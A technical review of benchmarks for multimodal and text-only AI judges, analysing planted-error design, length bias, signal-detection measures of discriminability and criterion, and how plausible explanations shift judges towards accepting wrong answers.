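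A second example, meant to show faulty logic, is also doubtful because the rewritten answer adds no invalid inference. The question asks for the name of an organelle, and both answers correctly identify it as a mitochondrion. The rewritten answer adds that the outer membrane seems slightly folded inward, that the inner folds look parallel and unbranched, and that chloroplasts have three membranes. The first two additions describe the picture, so any mistakes in them would be perception errors. The third is a claim about biology, and it is partly defensible because a chloroplast has two outer membranes and a separate set of membranes inside. The rewritten answer is also longer and full of qualifications, which gives a judge reasons to reject it that have nothing to do with logic.

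The incidental slips are also a mixed group. The instructions allowed the rewriting model to misspell a word, change a number (3.14 to 3.41, for instance) or leave out a short phrase, and to use one or two of these in each answer. A changed number can make a calculation wrong, while a missing phrase might do no harm. Omissions may also be unusually hard to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people and six vision-language models found omissions the hardest type of planted error to detect in reasoning about images, though those omissions were missing premises, which matter more than a dropped phrase. A separate score for each kind of slip would show whether judges miss serious mistakes or only trivial ones.

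The paper doesn't describe having people check that the planted errors made the answers worse. Examples like the mitochondrion suggest that some errors made the answers only slightly worse, or no worse at all. A judge that disagreed with the gold label on such a pair would be marked wrong for a reasonable verdict.

Even good planted errors may differ from the mistakes models make on their own. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, the judge Qwen3-8B was right on 38.0% of planted failures and 58.2% of natural ones, while trained classifiers did better on the planted failures. Part of the difference came from the tasks, since every coding failure was planted. Within a single domain, the researchers found no statistically clear difference between planted and natural failures for any method. The study did not use multimodal judges, so it is no basis for adjusting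 M-JudgeBench's scores, but it is a reason not to assume that a judge's score on planted errors will carry over to natural ones.

Using natural errors is a practical alternative to planting them, though it takes more work. For *VisualPRM* (2025), human experts marked whether each step was correct in 2,866 model-written solutions to multimodal questions, so the errors came from the models' own reasoning. Three of the question sources, MMMU, MathVision and MathVerse, also supplied questions for M-JudgeBench. Planting errors gives precise control over what differs between the answers, but labeling natural ones tests whether a judge can find the errors it will encounter in use.

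### The 960 hard cases

More than a quarter of M-JudgeBench consists of questions that all four answering models got wrong. Since no model had produced correct reasoning to use as the chosen answer, the researchers wrote it, usually just "Final Answer" followed by the correct result. The rejected answer is a detailed but incorrect solution from a strong model.

A judge can get such a pair right by solving the question itself, or by finding the mistake in the detailed solution and choosing the other answer. The questions are in the benchmark because strong models got them wrong, so both methods are difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V are also among the judges Chen and colleagues tested, so these four had to judge questions they had already failed to answer.

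Seventeen of the 20 models tested scored below 10% on this subtask. Chen and colleagues interpret such results as length bias, but the pairs differ in more than length. The short answer has no reasoning, while the long one gives a full argument, and the question is very hard. A judge that couldn't work out the correct answer would have some reason to prefer the detailed one, especially as the evaluation prompt instructed it to consider whether an answer omits essential reasoning. The prompt put correctness first, but that instruction is little help to a judge that can't determine which answer is correct.

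Two kinds of pairs that M-JudgeBench doesn't contain could separate these explanations. The first would include bare correct answers to easy questions. If judges also rejected those, difficulty would not be the main cause. The second would pair a detailed correct answer with a bare incorrect one. If judges preferred the detailed answer only slightly more often in these pairs than when the detailed answer was incorrect and the bare one correct, they would be responding to the presence of reasoning and hardly at all to correctness.

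Selecting questions that every model failed also concentrates errors in the answer keys. If 2% of the 3,276 keys were wrong, about 66 questions would be affected. Models that solved these questions correctly would appear to fail them, so most of the 66 could end up among the hard cases. If each question appeared once, they would make up as much as 7% of the 960 pairs, and in those pairs a judge would be penalised for rejecting a wrong answer. The true error rate is unknown. A good way to find such errors would be to have people check the questions on which all the models gave the same answer but the key gave a different one.

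The hard cases have a large effect on the overall score. A judge that got all of them wrong and every other pair right would score 74%. This makes two judges' overall scores difficult to compare without knowing how each did on this subtask.

### How the test conditions affect the scores

Models wrote every answer in M-JudgeBench except the bare answers in the hard cases, although Chen and colleagues say a good judge should also handle the styles of different individuals. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested text-only judges on real students' mathematical reasoning and on synthetic answers, and found that they did substantially worse on the students' work. A team grading students' homework would learn little from M-JudgeBench about how its judge would perform.

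The overlap between judges and answering models could also affect the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the number puzzle, it compares its own answer with GPT-4.1's. It may choose its own answer because it solves the puzzle the same way again, or because it prefers a familiar style. Either tendency would make its judgment more accurate when its own answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. *EngTrace* provides some evidence against favouritism, since removing judges from the same family as the model under assessment changed that model's score by at most 0.006. But that result concerns engineering solutions and different judges. Chen and colleagues could have tested the effect directly by leaving out the pairs that included a judge's own answer.

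The evaluation prompt may also make the general-purpose models look less biased than they are in ordinary use. It includes the instruction "Do not prefer longer reasoning by default" and a warning against being swayed by fluent style. The three specialised judges used their own prompts, with an added request to put accuracy first but without the same warnings, so differences between them and the general-purpose models could partly reflect the instructions.

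Chen and colleagues do not say how they decided which answer came first or report results with the order swapped. The text-only benchmark *JudgeBench* shows every pair in both orders, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on it. Without a swap, a judge that strongly favors one position can look as if it is guessing.

The paper gives no confidence intervals either. For a judge with accuracy *p* on *n* unrelated pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

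1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

An accuracy of 57% on the 326 short pairs from a single model has a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction. GPT-4.1 scored 56.1% on these pairs and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.4%, a difference too small to show that the smaller model is better. For the whole benchmark, the margin is about 1.6 points. The true margins are probably somewhat wider because some pairs share a question. The benchmark has 3,712 pairs but only 3,276 questions, so at least 436 pairs must reuse one.

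The researchers also did not have people take the test. Human scores would be most useful for the hard cases and the planted errors, where a low score could mean that the judge is poor, the task is extremely difficult or the gold label is wrong. If experts with enough time chose the bare correct answer in most of the 960 hard cases, the judges' failures there would be much more worrying than if experts did little better than the judges.

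## What the scores show: telling right from wrong versus favouring length or plausibility

Twelve of the 20 existing models that Chen and colleagues tested on M-JudgeBench scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 64.76%, GPT-5 in thinking mode came second with 56.60%, and the other 18 scored between about 40% and 55%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones.

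The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven judges on five of the ten subtasks. The first two columns of scores cover pairs of short answers, written either by the same model or by two different models.

| Judge | Short answers, one model | Short answers, two models | Bare correct answer | Misread image | Incidental slip | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 87.2 | 23.3 | 99.2 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
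| GPT-5, thinking | 56.8 | 67.7 | 20.6 | 96.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| Seed1.6-VL | 60.4 | 70.7 | 9.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.1 | 60.9 | 4.4 | 93.5 | 83.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 63.6 | 4.4 | 90.3 | 70.2 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 46.3 | 47.8 | 35.5 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 52.5 | 4.4 | 54.8 | 41.3 | 39.6 |

The large models found most of the planted errors. On the 960 pairs that set a bare correct answer against a detailed wrong one, scores ranged from 2% for MiMo-VL-7B to 36% for LLaVA. Thinking raised GPT-5's score on these pairs from 9.1% to 20.6%, but raised GLM-4.5V's only from 6.8% to 7.9%.

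A judge that guessed would get about 480 of the 960 pairs right, and rarely fewer than 450 or more than 510. GPT-4.1 got 42 right. To be wrong that often, a judge has to tell the two kinds of answer apart and consistently pick the wrong kind. Reversing all of GPT-4.1's verdicts on these pairs would give a score of 96%. The verdicts on bare answers are among the least random in the whole benchmark, although Chen and colleagues describe judges' verdicts on answers of very unequal length as showing "significant randomness". The best score on this subtask is 36%, from LLaVA, a 2024 model that scored close to 50% on almost everything else. Its score probably reflects a weaker preference for the wrong kind of answer, not better judgment.

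### Equal accuracy, opposite leanings

On M-JudgeBench's pairs of short and long reasoning, GPT-4.1 was right 33.54% of the time when the short answer was correct and 79.38% when the long one was. GPT-4o scored 60.62% and 52.62%, respectively. Both judges average about 56.5%, so they look alike on a single score, but GPT-4.1 picked the longer answer in 73% of the pairs and GPT-4o in 46%.

Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception, can measure a judge's ability to tell right from wrong separately from its tendency to accept or reject answers. It assumes that the judge gives each answer an internal score for how good it seems. Correct answers score higher on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every answer that scores above a cut-off. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured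 in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

Neither quantity is visible directly, but a judge's error rates are enough to estimate both. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell right from wrong at all. A negative c means that it leans towards accepting.

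For pairs of unequal length, picking the shorter answer can count as rejecting the longer one. If S is the judge's accuracy when the short answer is correct and L its accuracy when the long answer is correct, the formulas become

d′ = z(S) + z(L)

c = ½ [z(S) − z(L)],

and a negative c now means a leaning towards the longer answer. For GPT-4.1, z(0.335) is −0.43 and z(0.794) is 0.82, which gives a d′ of 0.39 and a c of −0.62. The values below follow from the published accuracies in the same way.

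| Judge | Right when short is correct (%) | Right when long is correct (%) | Average (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 0.94 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 47.4 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 0.52 | −0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9 | 40.3 | 58.6 | 0.49 | +0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 52.6 | 56.6 | 0.34 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5 | 79.4 | 56.5 | 0.39 | −0.62 |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking | 34.2 | 70.2 | 52.2 | 0.12 | −0.47 |
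| UnifiedReward | 52.6 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 0.06 | +0.03 |

With 325 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 5 points, which corresponds to roughly 0.2 for d′ and 0.1 for c. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o differ in leaning by far more than the margin of error, but their difference in ability is well within it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B behave like the invented Judges A and B, with similar averages and opposite faults. UnifiedReward has almost no leaning on these pairs, but also almost no ability to tell which answer is correct.

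If GPT-4.1 kept its d′ of 0.39 but lost its preference for length entirely, its average would rise only from 56.5% to about 58%. A developer could therefore remove a serious bias, see almost no improvement in the score, and still have a weak judge.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), a study of text-only models answering trivia questions, shows why the difference matters when choosing a remedy. Llama 3 did slightly better than Mistral on a standard measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. But Mistral was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a discriminability of 1.97 against Llama 3's 1.39, and it accepted answers more readily. A developer who looked only at the confidence measure might have concluded that Mistral was the worse model, when it needed a stricter cut-off.

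In the same study, two ways of testing the same models gave d′ values that differed by 1.9 on average, so d′ shouldn't be compared across tests. The values in the table come from choices between two answers, for which textbooks often divide d′ by √2, so they can be used to compare these judges with one another but not with judges that mark single answers. They also depend on the assumption that the judge's internal measure of quality follows normal curves of equal width, which can't be tested with one pair of accuracies.

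### Length, padding and missing reasoning

GPT-4o slightly favoured short reasoning, yet it chose the bare correct answer only 4.4% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B strongly favoured short reasoning and chose the bare correct answer 3.5% of the time. A general preference for longer text can't explain either result, so the lack of reasoning or the difficulty of the questions probably matters more.

UnifiedReward is close to guessing when it chooses between short and long reasoning. Its score of about 25% in the length-bias category, which combines both kinds of pair, is low almost entirely because of the bare answers, so the score can make the judge's preference for long answers look more general than it is.

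Studies of text-only judges have isolated length more cleanly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a model to make solutions to school mathematics problems at least two to three times longer without changing the answer. Five reward models then compared correct solutions with incorrect ones. Four of the five were more accurate when the concise solution was correct. For example, a Llama-based model from AllenAI scored 81.2% when the concise solution was correct and 56.2% when the verbose one was. An older model, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 49.5% and 83.7% respectively.

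A correction meant to cancel the length bias raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on correct verbose solutions to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. The model therefore had more ability than its biased verdicts suggested. DeBERTa's scores also became nearly equal, but at 45.8% and 46.6%, they were no better than guessing. Equal accuracy on verbose and concise solutions is therefore not enough to show that a correction worked, since it may have removed the ability along with the bias.

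Preferring the longer answer is sometimes right. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five text-only judges on pairs of answers in which one was either truncated or padded. All five preferred the complete answer to the truncated one at least 88% of the time. Three also favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised the padding. A test that used only truncated answers would have missed this difference.

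People also prefer longer answers, so some studies compare a judge's preference for length with theirs. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for text-only judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than the human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. The most direct evidence comes from responses that the annotators rated as tied. When a judge chose a winner among these, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Since the annotators saw no difference in quality, a judge's ability to recognise better answers can't explain much of that preference.

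### A rule that beats 19 of the 20 judges

M-JudgeBench's overall score rewards a preference for short answers. Always picking the shorter answer gets 1,285 of the 1,610 length-bias pairs (79.8%) right. If a program that can't read followed this rule and flipped a coin for the remaining 2,102 pairs, it could expect another 1,051 correct verdicts, for an overall score of

(1,285 + 1,051) ÷ 3,712 = 62.9%.

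This score is calculated from the published figures, and Chen and colleagues do not report it. The program, which always picks the shorter answer, would score higher than every existing judge they tested except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Always picking the longer answer would score 37.1%.

Adding the rule to a real judge has an even larger effect. GPT-4.1 scored 50.4% overall. If it always chose the shorter answer in the length-bias pairs and kept all its other verdicts, it would score 74.0%, about nine points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, without being any better at recognising a correct answer.

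The weighting also affects the ranking. Without the 960 pairs that contain a bare answer, the picture changes as follows:

| Judge | Overall (%) | Without bare-answer pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 56.6 | 69.1 |
| Seed1.6-VL | 55.3 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 44.8 | 59.2 |
| Always shorter, otherwise guessing | 62.9 | 50.0 |

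Seed1.6-VL overtakes GPT-5, and LLaVA falls from just above InternVL3.5-4B to ten points below it. LLaVA had ranked that high because its choices were close to random on pairs that other judges systematically got wrong.

It is better to report the bare answers separately than to leave them out, which would hide a serious weakness. For short against long reasoning, averaging the two accuracies with equal weight gives a judge that always picks the shorter response, or always the longer one, a score of exactly 50%. The bare answers can't be averaged this way because M-JudgeBench has no bare wrong answers to balance them. Until someone adds such pairs, a higher overall score could mean that a judge has become more accurate or only that it has learned to prefer short answers. Training on pairs of unequal length could easily produce either result.

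### The same answer with and without an explanation

The detailed wrong answers in M-JudgeBench differ from the bare answers they are paired with in both the final answer and the reasoning. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation. Their benchmark, JUPE, gives a judge an image, a question and a single answer, but no answer key. The judge rates the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted both "incorrect" ratings as rejections.

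The main test uses 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Each answer then appeared alone and with several kinds of explanation. A plain explanation justified the answer after the fact in 80 to 100 words. A step-by-step explanation was the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer. The other kinds were deliberately persuasive arguments and two controls: an explanation that sounded careful but contained nothing specific, and an explanation taken from a different question.

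The test covered fourteen judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives their average rejection rates and the average change in c and d′ relative to the condition without an explanation. A negative change in c is a shift towards acceptance.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 | – | – |
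| Plain | 29.7 | 12.6 | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step by step | 28.6 | 11.7 | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9 | 12.6 | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5 | 25.1 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| From another question | 74.5 | 54.0 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Ordinary explanations cut judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 points, and persuasive arguments lowered it no more than plain ones did. Judges also accepted correct answers more often. Even when a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was attached, compared with 10% for an empty explanation.

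A judge's rejection rate for wrong answers should be read alongside its rejection rate for correct ones. Without explanations, the small Qwen3-VL-2B had the best record on wrong answers, rejecting 66.7% of them, compared with 61.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Qwen3-VL-2B mostly rejected answers whether they were right or wrong. It rejected 60.7% of the correct answers, compared with 9.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their d′ values, which measure how well each judge separates right answers from wrong ones, are about 0.16 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 1.60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

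### Why accuracy hardly changed

Average accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a plain explanation, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also about 9 more of the 84 correct ones, so the gains nearly cancelled the losses.

This balance depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 80% of the answers had been wrong, the same changes in rejection rates would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points. If 80% had been correct, accuracy would have risen by about 6 points, and the explanations would have seemed to improve the judges. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy did rise, by 1.7 to 6.7 points, even though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

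A developer who uses a judge to measure another model's success rate would see the shift only as better results. In JUPE, 47% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers were correct, but the judges on average accepted about 67% of all answers without explanations and about 78% with plain ones. The judges already overestimated the model's performance without explanations, and asking it to justify its answers would have added another 12 points to its apparent success rate.

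Similar errors occur in benchmarks already in use. *MemLens* (2026), which tests the long-term memory of vision-language models, uses Qwen3-VL-235B as a judge. A check of 800 of the judge's verdicts found 29 wrong acceptances and 2 wrong rejections. The sample deliberately included doubtful cases, so these numbers don't give an overall error rate, but the judge clearly erred towards acceptance. It was also more lenient with answers of one to three words, whereas M-JudgeBench's judges nearly always rejected bare answers when a detailed alternative was available. A bias found in one format may therefore not carry over to another.

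Cai and colleagues conclude that explanations shifted the judges' criterion without clearly changing their discriminability (d′), the ability to tell right from wrong. The evidence for the shift is strong, since 12 of the 14 judges moved towards acceptance under the three plausible kinds of explanation and the 95% intervals exclude zero. The evidence on discriminability is less precise, with an interval for the change in d′ under plain explanations of −0.16 to +0.26. The average rejection rates without explanations correspond to a d′ of about 0.54, so the data can't rule out a loss of more than a quarter of the judges' ability, or a larger gain.

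Errors in the answer key could also make these estimates less accurate. When four people checked a sample of the items, a majority agreed with the key on 93% of them. But every condition uses the same answers and labels, so faulty labels can't explain the shift.

### Which judges resisted, and when

The controls make it unlikely that judges react only to the presence of extra text. An empty explanation made them slightly stricter. An unrelated one made all 14 judges stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the correct answers. In one example, the question was about GDP per capita, and the borrowed explanation described Tajikistan's share of the burden of a disease. The judges were asked only whether the final answer was correct, so they should have ignored the irrelevant text, but the quality of the explanation shifted their verdicts toward both acceptance and rejection.

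Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two exceptions to the shift towards acceptance, for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter by almost the same amount with plain, step-by-step, persuasive and empty explanations, so their content seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right from wrong. Its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, but it also rose by 0.29 with empty ones, so useful content can't explain the whole improvement.

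These results for single judges are less certain than the averages. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1% to 38.5% with plain explanations, a difference of ten answers. On a separate set of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, its rate fell from 75.0% to 70.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed on that set, from 92.5% to 90.8%, while the open-source judges' rates fell by an average of 20.3 points.

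Judges sometimes accepted wrong answers even to questions they could answer correctly themselves. Cai and colleagues also prepared 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own but rejected only 84% of the wrong answers, and only 77% when the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, yet persuasive explanations still lowered its rejection rate by about 7 points.

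All the main results come from judges running at the lowest reasoning setting their providers offered. Allowing more reasoning might help, but one check with six open-source judges was discouraging. When these judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, their average score for wrong answers without explanations rose from 55.5 to 61.9, with ratings converted to a 0–100 scale. Plain explanations still added 11.5 points. This doesn't settle how well strong proprietary models would do with long reasoning.

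In another check, the researchers merged the answer and explanation into one response, which is closer to how developers often use judges. Plain explanations then raised the ratings of wrong answers by 22.7 points, compared with 14.1 when the fields were separate. JUPE's main results may therefore understate the problem for judges that read ordinary chatbot responses.

### Instructions that ask for caution

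Cai and colleagues gave ten of the judges persuasive explanations and tried five one-sentence additions to the judging instructions. On average, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 24.4% with one. Telling them to be conservative raised the latter figure to 30.4%, recovering less than half of the loss. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%, and two different warnings about the explanation raised it to about 25%. Asking for a summary of the explanation did not help on average.

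The effects varied widely between judges. The instruction to be conservative had the largest effect on Gemma 3 12B, raising its rejection rate from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers and from 9.8% to 24.8% for correct ones. Its d′ stayed at 0.64 while c moved from −0.97 to −0.36, so the judge became stricter but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Given the same instruction, InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than before.

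*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested how instructions affect whether 13 language models comply with requests or refuse them. The type of instruction had a larger effect on the criterion (partial η², a measure of effect size, of 0.286) than on discriminability (0.080). The models weren't acting as judges, but the result fits what happened to Gemma 3 12B. A developer can often use instructions to choose which errors a judge makes more of, but should measure both kinds of error on that particular judge before relying on the instructions.

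## Verdicts should change when quality changes, and only then

The judges in JUPE often changed their verdict on an answer when an explanation was added, even though the answer itself stayed the same. A judge can also fail by keeping its verdict when an answer gets worse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* measured both failures in text-only judges.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Suppose a judge J gives the verdict J(x) on an item x, and an edit T turns the item into T(x). Some edits leave the correct verdict as it was, and others change it. Chen and colleagues define a probability for each kind:

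S = P[J(T(x)) = J(x)], for edits that preserve the correct verdict

R = P[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], for edits that change the correct verdict.

S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. An ideal judge scores 1 on both. As defined, R counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction.

Whether an edit changes quality depends on the criterion. Rewriting a casual answer in formal language should affect a verdict on tone but not one on accuracy. The size of the edit doesn't settle the question, since changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false, while rewording a whole paragraph may leave its quality unchanged.

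### Why one number is not enough

Two useless judges show why a developer needs both probabilities. The table adds a coin-flipper and an ideal judge for comparison.

| Judge | S | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flips a coin between two verdicts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

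A judge that always gives the same verdict would pass every test for bias without reading the text, but it would miss every new error. A second judge, which changes its verdict after any edit, would react to every new error and every new comma. The second judge is hypothetical, because a real one would have to detect that someone had edited the text. Averaging the scores for detecting errors and ignoring harmless edits gives both judges 0.5, so the average can't distinguish between them.

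Chen and colleagues go further and argue that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. That is too strong, since the product of S and R is 0 for both useless judges and 1 for the ideal judge. But the product doesn't show which fault a judge has, because a judge with an S of 0.9 and an R of 0.3 gets the same result as one with the numbers reversed.

They also prove that any combination of S and R is possible, so knowing one places no limit on the other. Many studies measure only invariance, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would get a perfect score. *JudgeSense* (2026), for example, reworded the requests given to 25 judges and found that agreement fell on all four tasks.

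*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested both sensitivity to changes in quality and invariance to harmless edits, although Chen and colleagues later believed that nobody had measured sensitivity in judges before. It used 2,400 edited answers, of which 1,884 were worse than the originals and 516 deserved the same score. When GPT-4 Turbo marked single answers and explained its marks, adding a rubric raised the share of harmless edits that left the score unchanged, from 71% to 96%. It also raised the share of planted factual errors that left the score unchanged, from 54% to 73%. A test of invariance alone would have shown a clear improvement and missed the rise in undetected errors. Part of the reason may be that the rubric offered only three marks, which makes any change of score less likely.

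### Setting the cut-off from outside

A judge that needs a lot of evidence before it changes its verdict tends to have a high S and a low R. Comparing two judges at their default settings therefore mixes differences in ability with differences in how much evidence they require. For error rates, d′ and c are used to separate the two.

Commercial judges' cut-offs aren't visible, so Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade on a fixed scale and turned the grades into verdicts themselves. Suppose a judge rates how far a claim exceeds its evidence as 4 before an edit and 6 after it. The verdict changes if the cut-off is 5 but not if it is 7. Trying every cut-off gives a curve of possible S and R values for each judge.

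Comparing the judges' curves can reverse a comparison made at their default settings. For example, Judge C might be able to reach any combination of S and R that adds up to 1, and Judge D any combination that adds up to 1.05. At the default settings, C has an R of 0.9 and an S of 0.1, while D has an R of 0.1 and an S of 0.95, so C looks far more sensitive. But with a different cut-off, D could match C's R of 0.9 and have an S of 0.15, so D is the better judge.

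Chen and colleagues compared judges at cut-offs that gave an S of at least 0.90. This matches the judges only approximately, partly because some had few usable cut-offs, such as GLM-4.7 Flash with two. Claude Haiku 4.5 had nine, but it gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time.

### What seven text judges missed

The edits all concerned whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Take the cautious claim that a method may improve performance in one basin. A scope edit broadens the claim, for instance to all basins. A strength edit keeps the claim to that basin but states it more strongly, saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. The study used four types of scope edit and three types of strength edit.

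Models from separate families wrote, checked and judged the edits, but people decided whether the correct verdict had changed. Three annotators read the evidence and the two versions in random order, then marked which version, if either, claimed too much. On average, any two annotators agreed on 85% of the 478 pairs. Of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict, 246 passed this check.

An earlier version of the process shows why people had to judge the edits. It required a model to confirm that each edit made the claim broader, and the model rejected all 12 of the valid strength edits it saw. In its notes, it identified each change but judged it unimportant. A test built that way would have contained only changes that a model could already recognize as making a claim broader.

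The harmless edits were harder to validate, and only 96 of 190 were kept. Two of the five types made sentences longer, and the annotators could not agree that these left the claims unchanged. Chen and colleagues dropped both types, leaving only changes to formatting, style and word order. S therefore does not cover length bias, one of the best-known faults of judges.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
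|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

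On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. They reacted to overclaiming almost six times as often as to harmless changes, but still missed more than two thirds of it. Most of the seven judges are small or low-cost models, so stronger ones might do better. The study covers four domains but does not report results for each, so the average may hide differences between them.

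Every judge detected wider scope more often than greater strength, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The average gap was 0.121, with an uncertainty interval from 0.052 to 0.189. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and said they would treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation, so the result only just passed their test.

The individual edits don't divide neatly either. Judges noticed a strengthened quantifier 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge, such as "may", 21.0% of the time. But they noticed a deleted condition, which is also a strength edit, 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the scope edits. Judges noticed added intensifiers, such as "markedly", only 23.5% of the time, so the difficulty of spotting a missing word may explain some of these differences but not all of them.

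The paper's abstract also says that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but Chen and colleagues had not run that experiment. They also had not tested their prediction that combining several verdicts would raise S without raising R.

### Gold labels that surface features can predict

Judges that miss so much can still agree well with gold labels if the labels are partly predictable from features unrelated to quality. To measure how predictable they are, Chen and colleagues trained three simple predictors without giving them the question. One used only an answer's length, another used counts of features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters.

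Chen and colleagues audited five public sets of labels, four of which contain response pairs. On those four, the predictors matched 54.7% to 67.4% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. Either people's preferences there depend heavily on surface features such as length, or better answers also tend to differ in those features.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) designed *RewardBench*, a text-only benchmark, so that chosen answers were similar in length to rejected ones or shorter. This was meant to stop judges from scoring well by favoring longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that it reversed the shortcut, so that always picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs. M-JudgeBench's overall score also rewards always picking the shorter answer.

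The trained predictors reached 62.4% on RewardBench, but some of that score may reflect content. In 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal. A predictor that learned to recognise refusals by their wording could get those pairs right without measuring length or formatting.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead presents each answer in several styles, so that a concise correct answer sometimes competes with a verbose wrong one. The predictors did worst on this benchmark, at 54.7%. Varying style within a benchmark seems to work better than balancing one feature across it. Li and colleagues made the weaker kind of check on VL-RewardBench, where differences in length centre on zero. This balance makes a simple length rule unlikely to work, but it can't show how well a predictor could do using length, formatting and wording together.

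These results make high agreement harder to interpret. A judge that agrees with 80% of MT-Bench's votes might be right 80% of the time whether or not surface features point to the better answer. Or it might be right on all of the 67.4% of pairs that the predictor gets right and on only 39% of the others, in which case it does worse than guessing when surface features are misleading. A developer can tell these two cases apart by reporting accuracy separately for the pairs that the predictor gets wrong.

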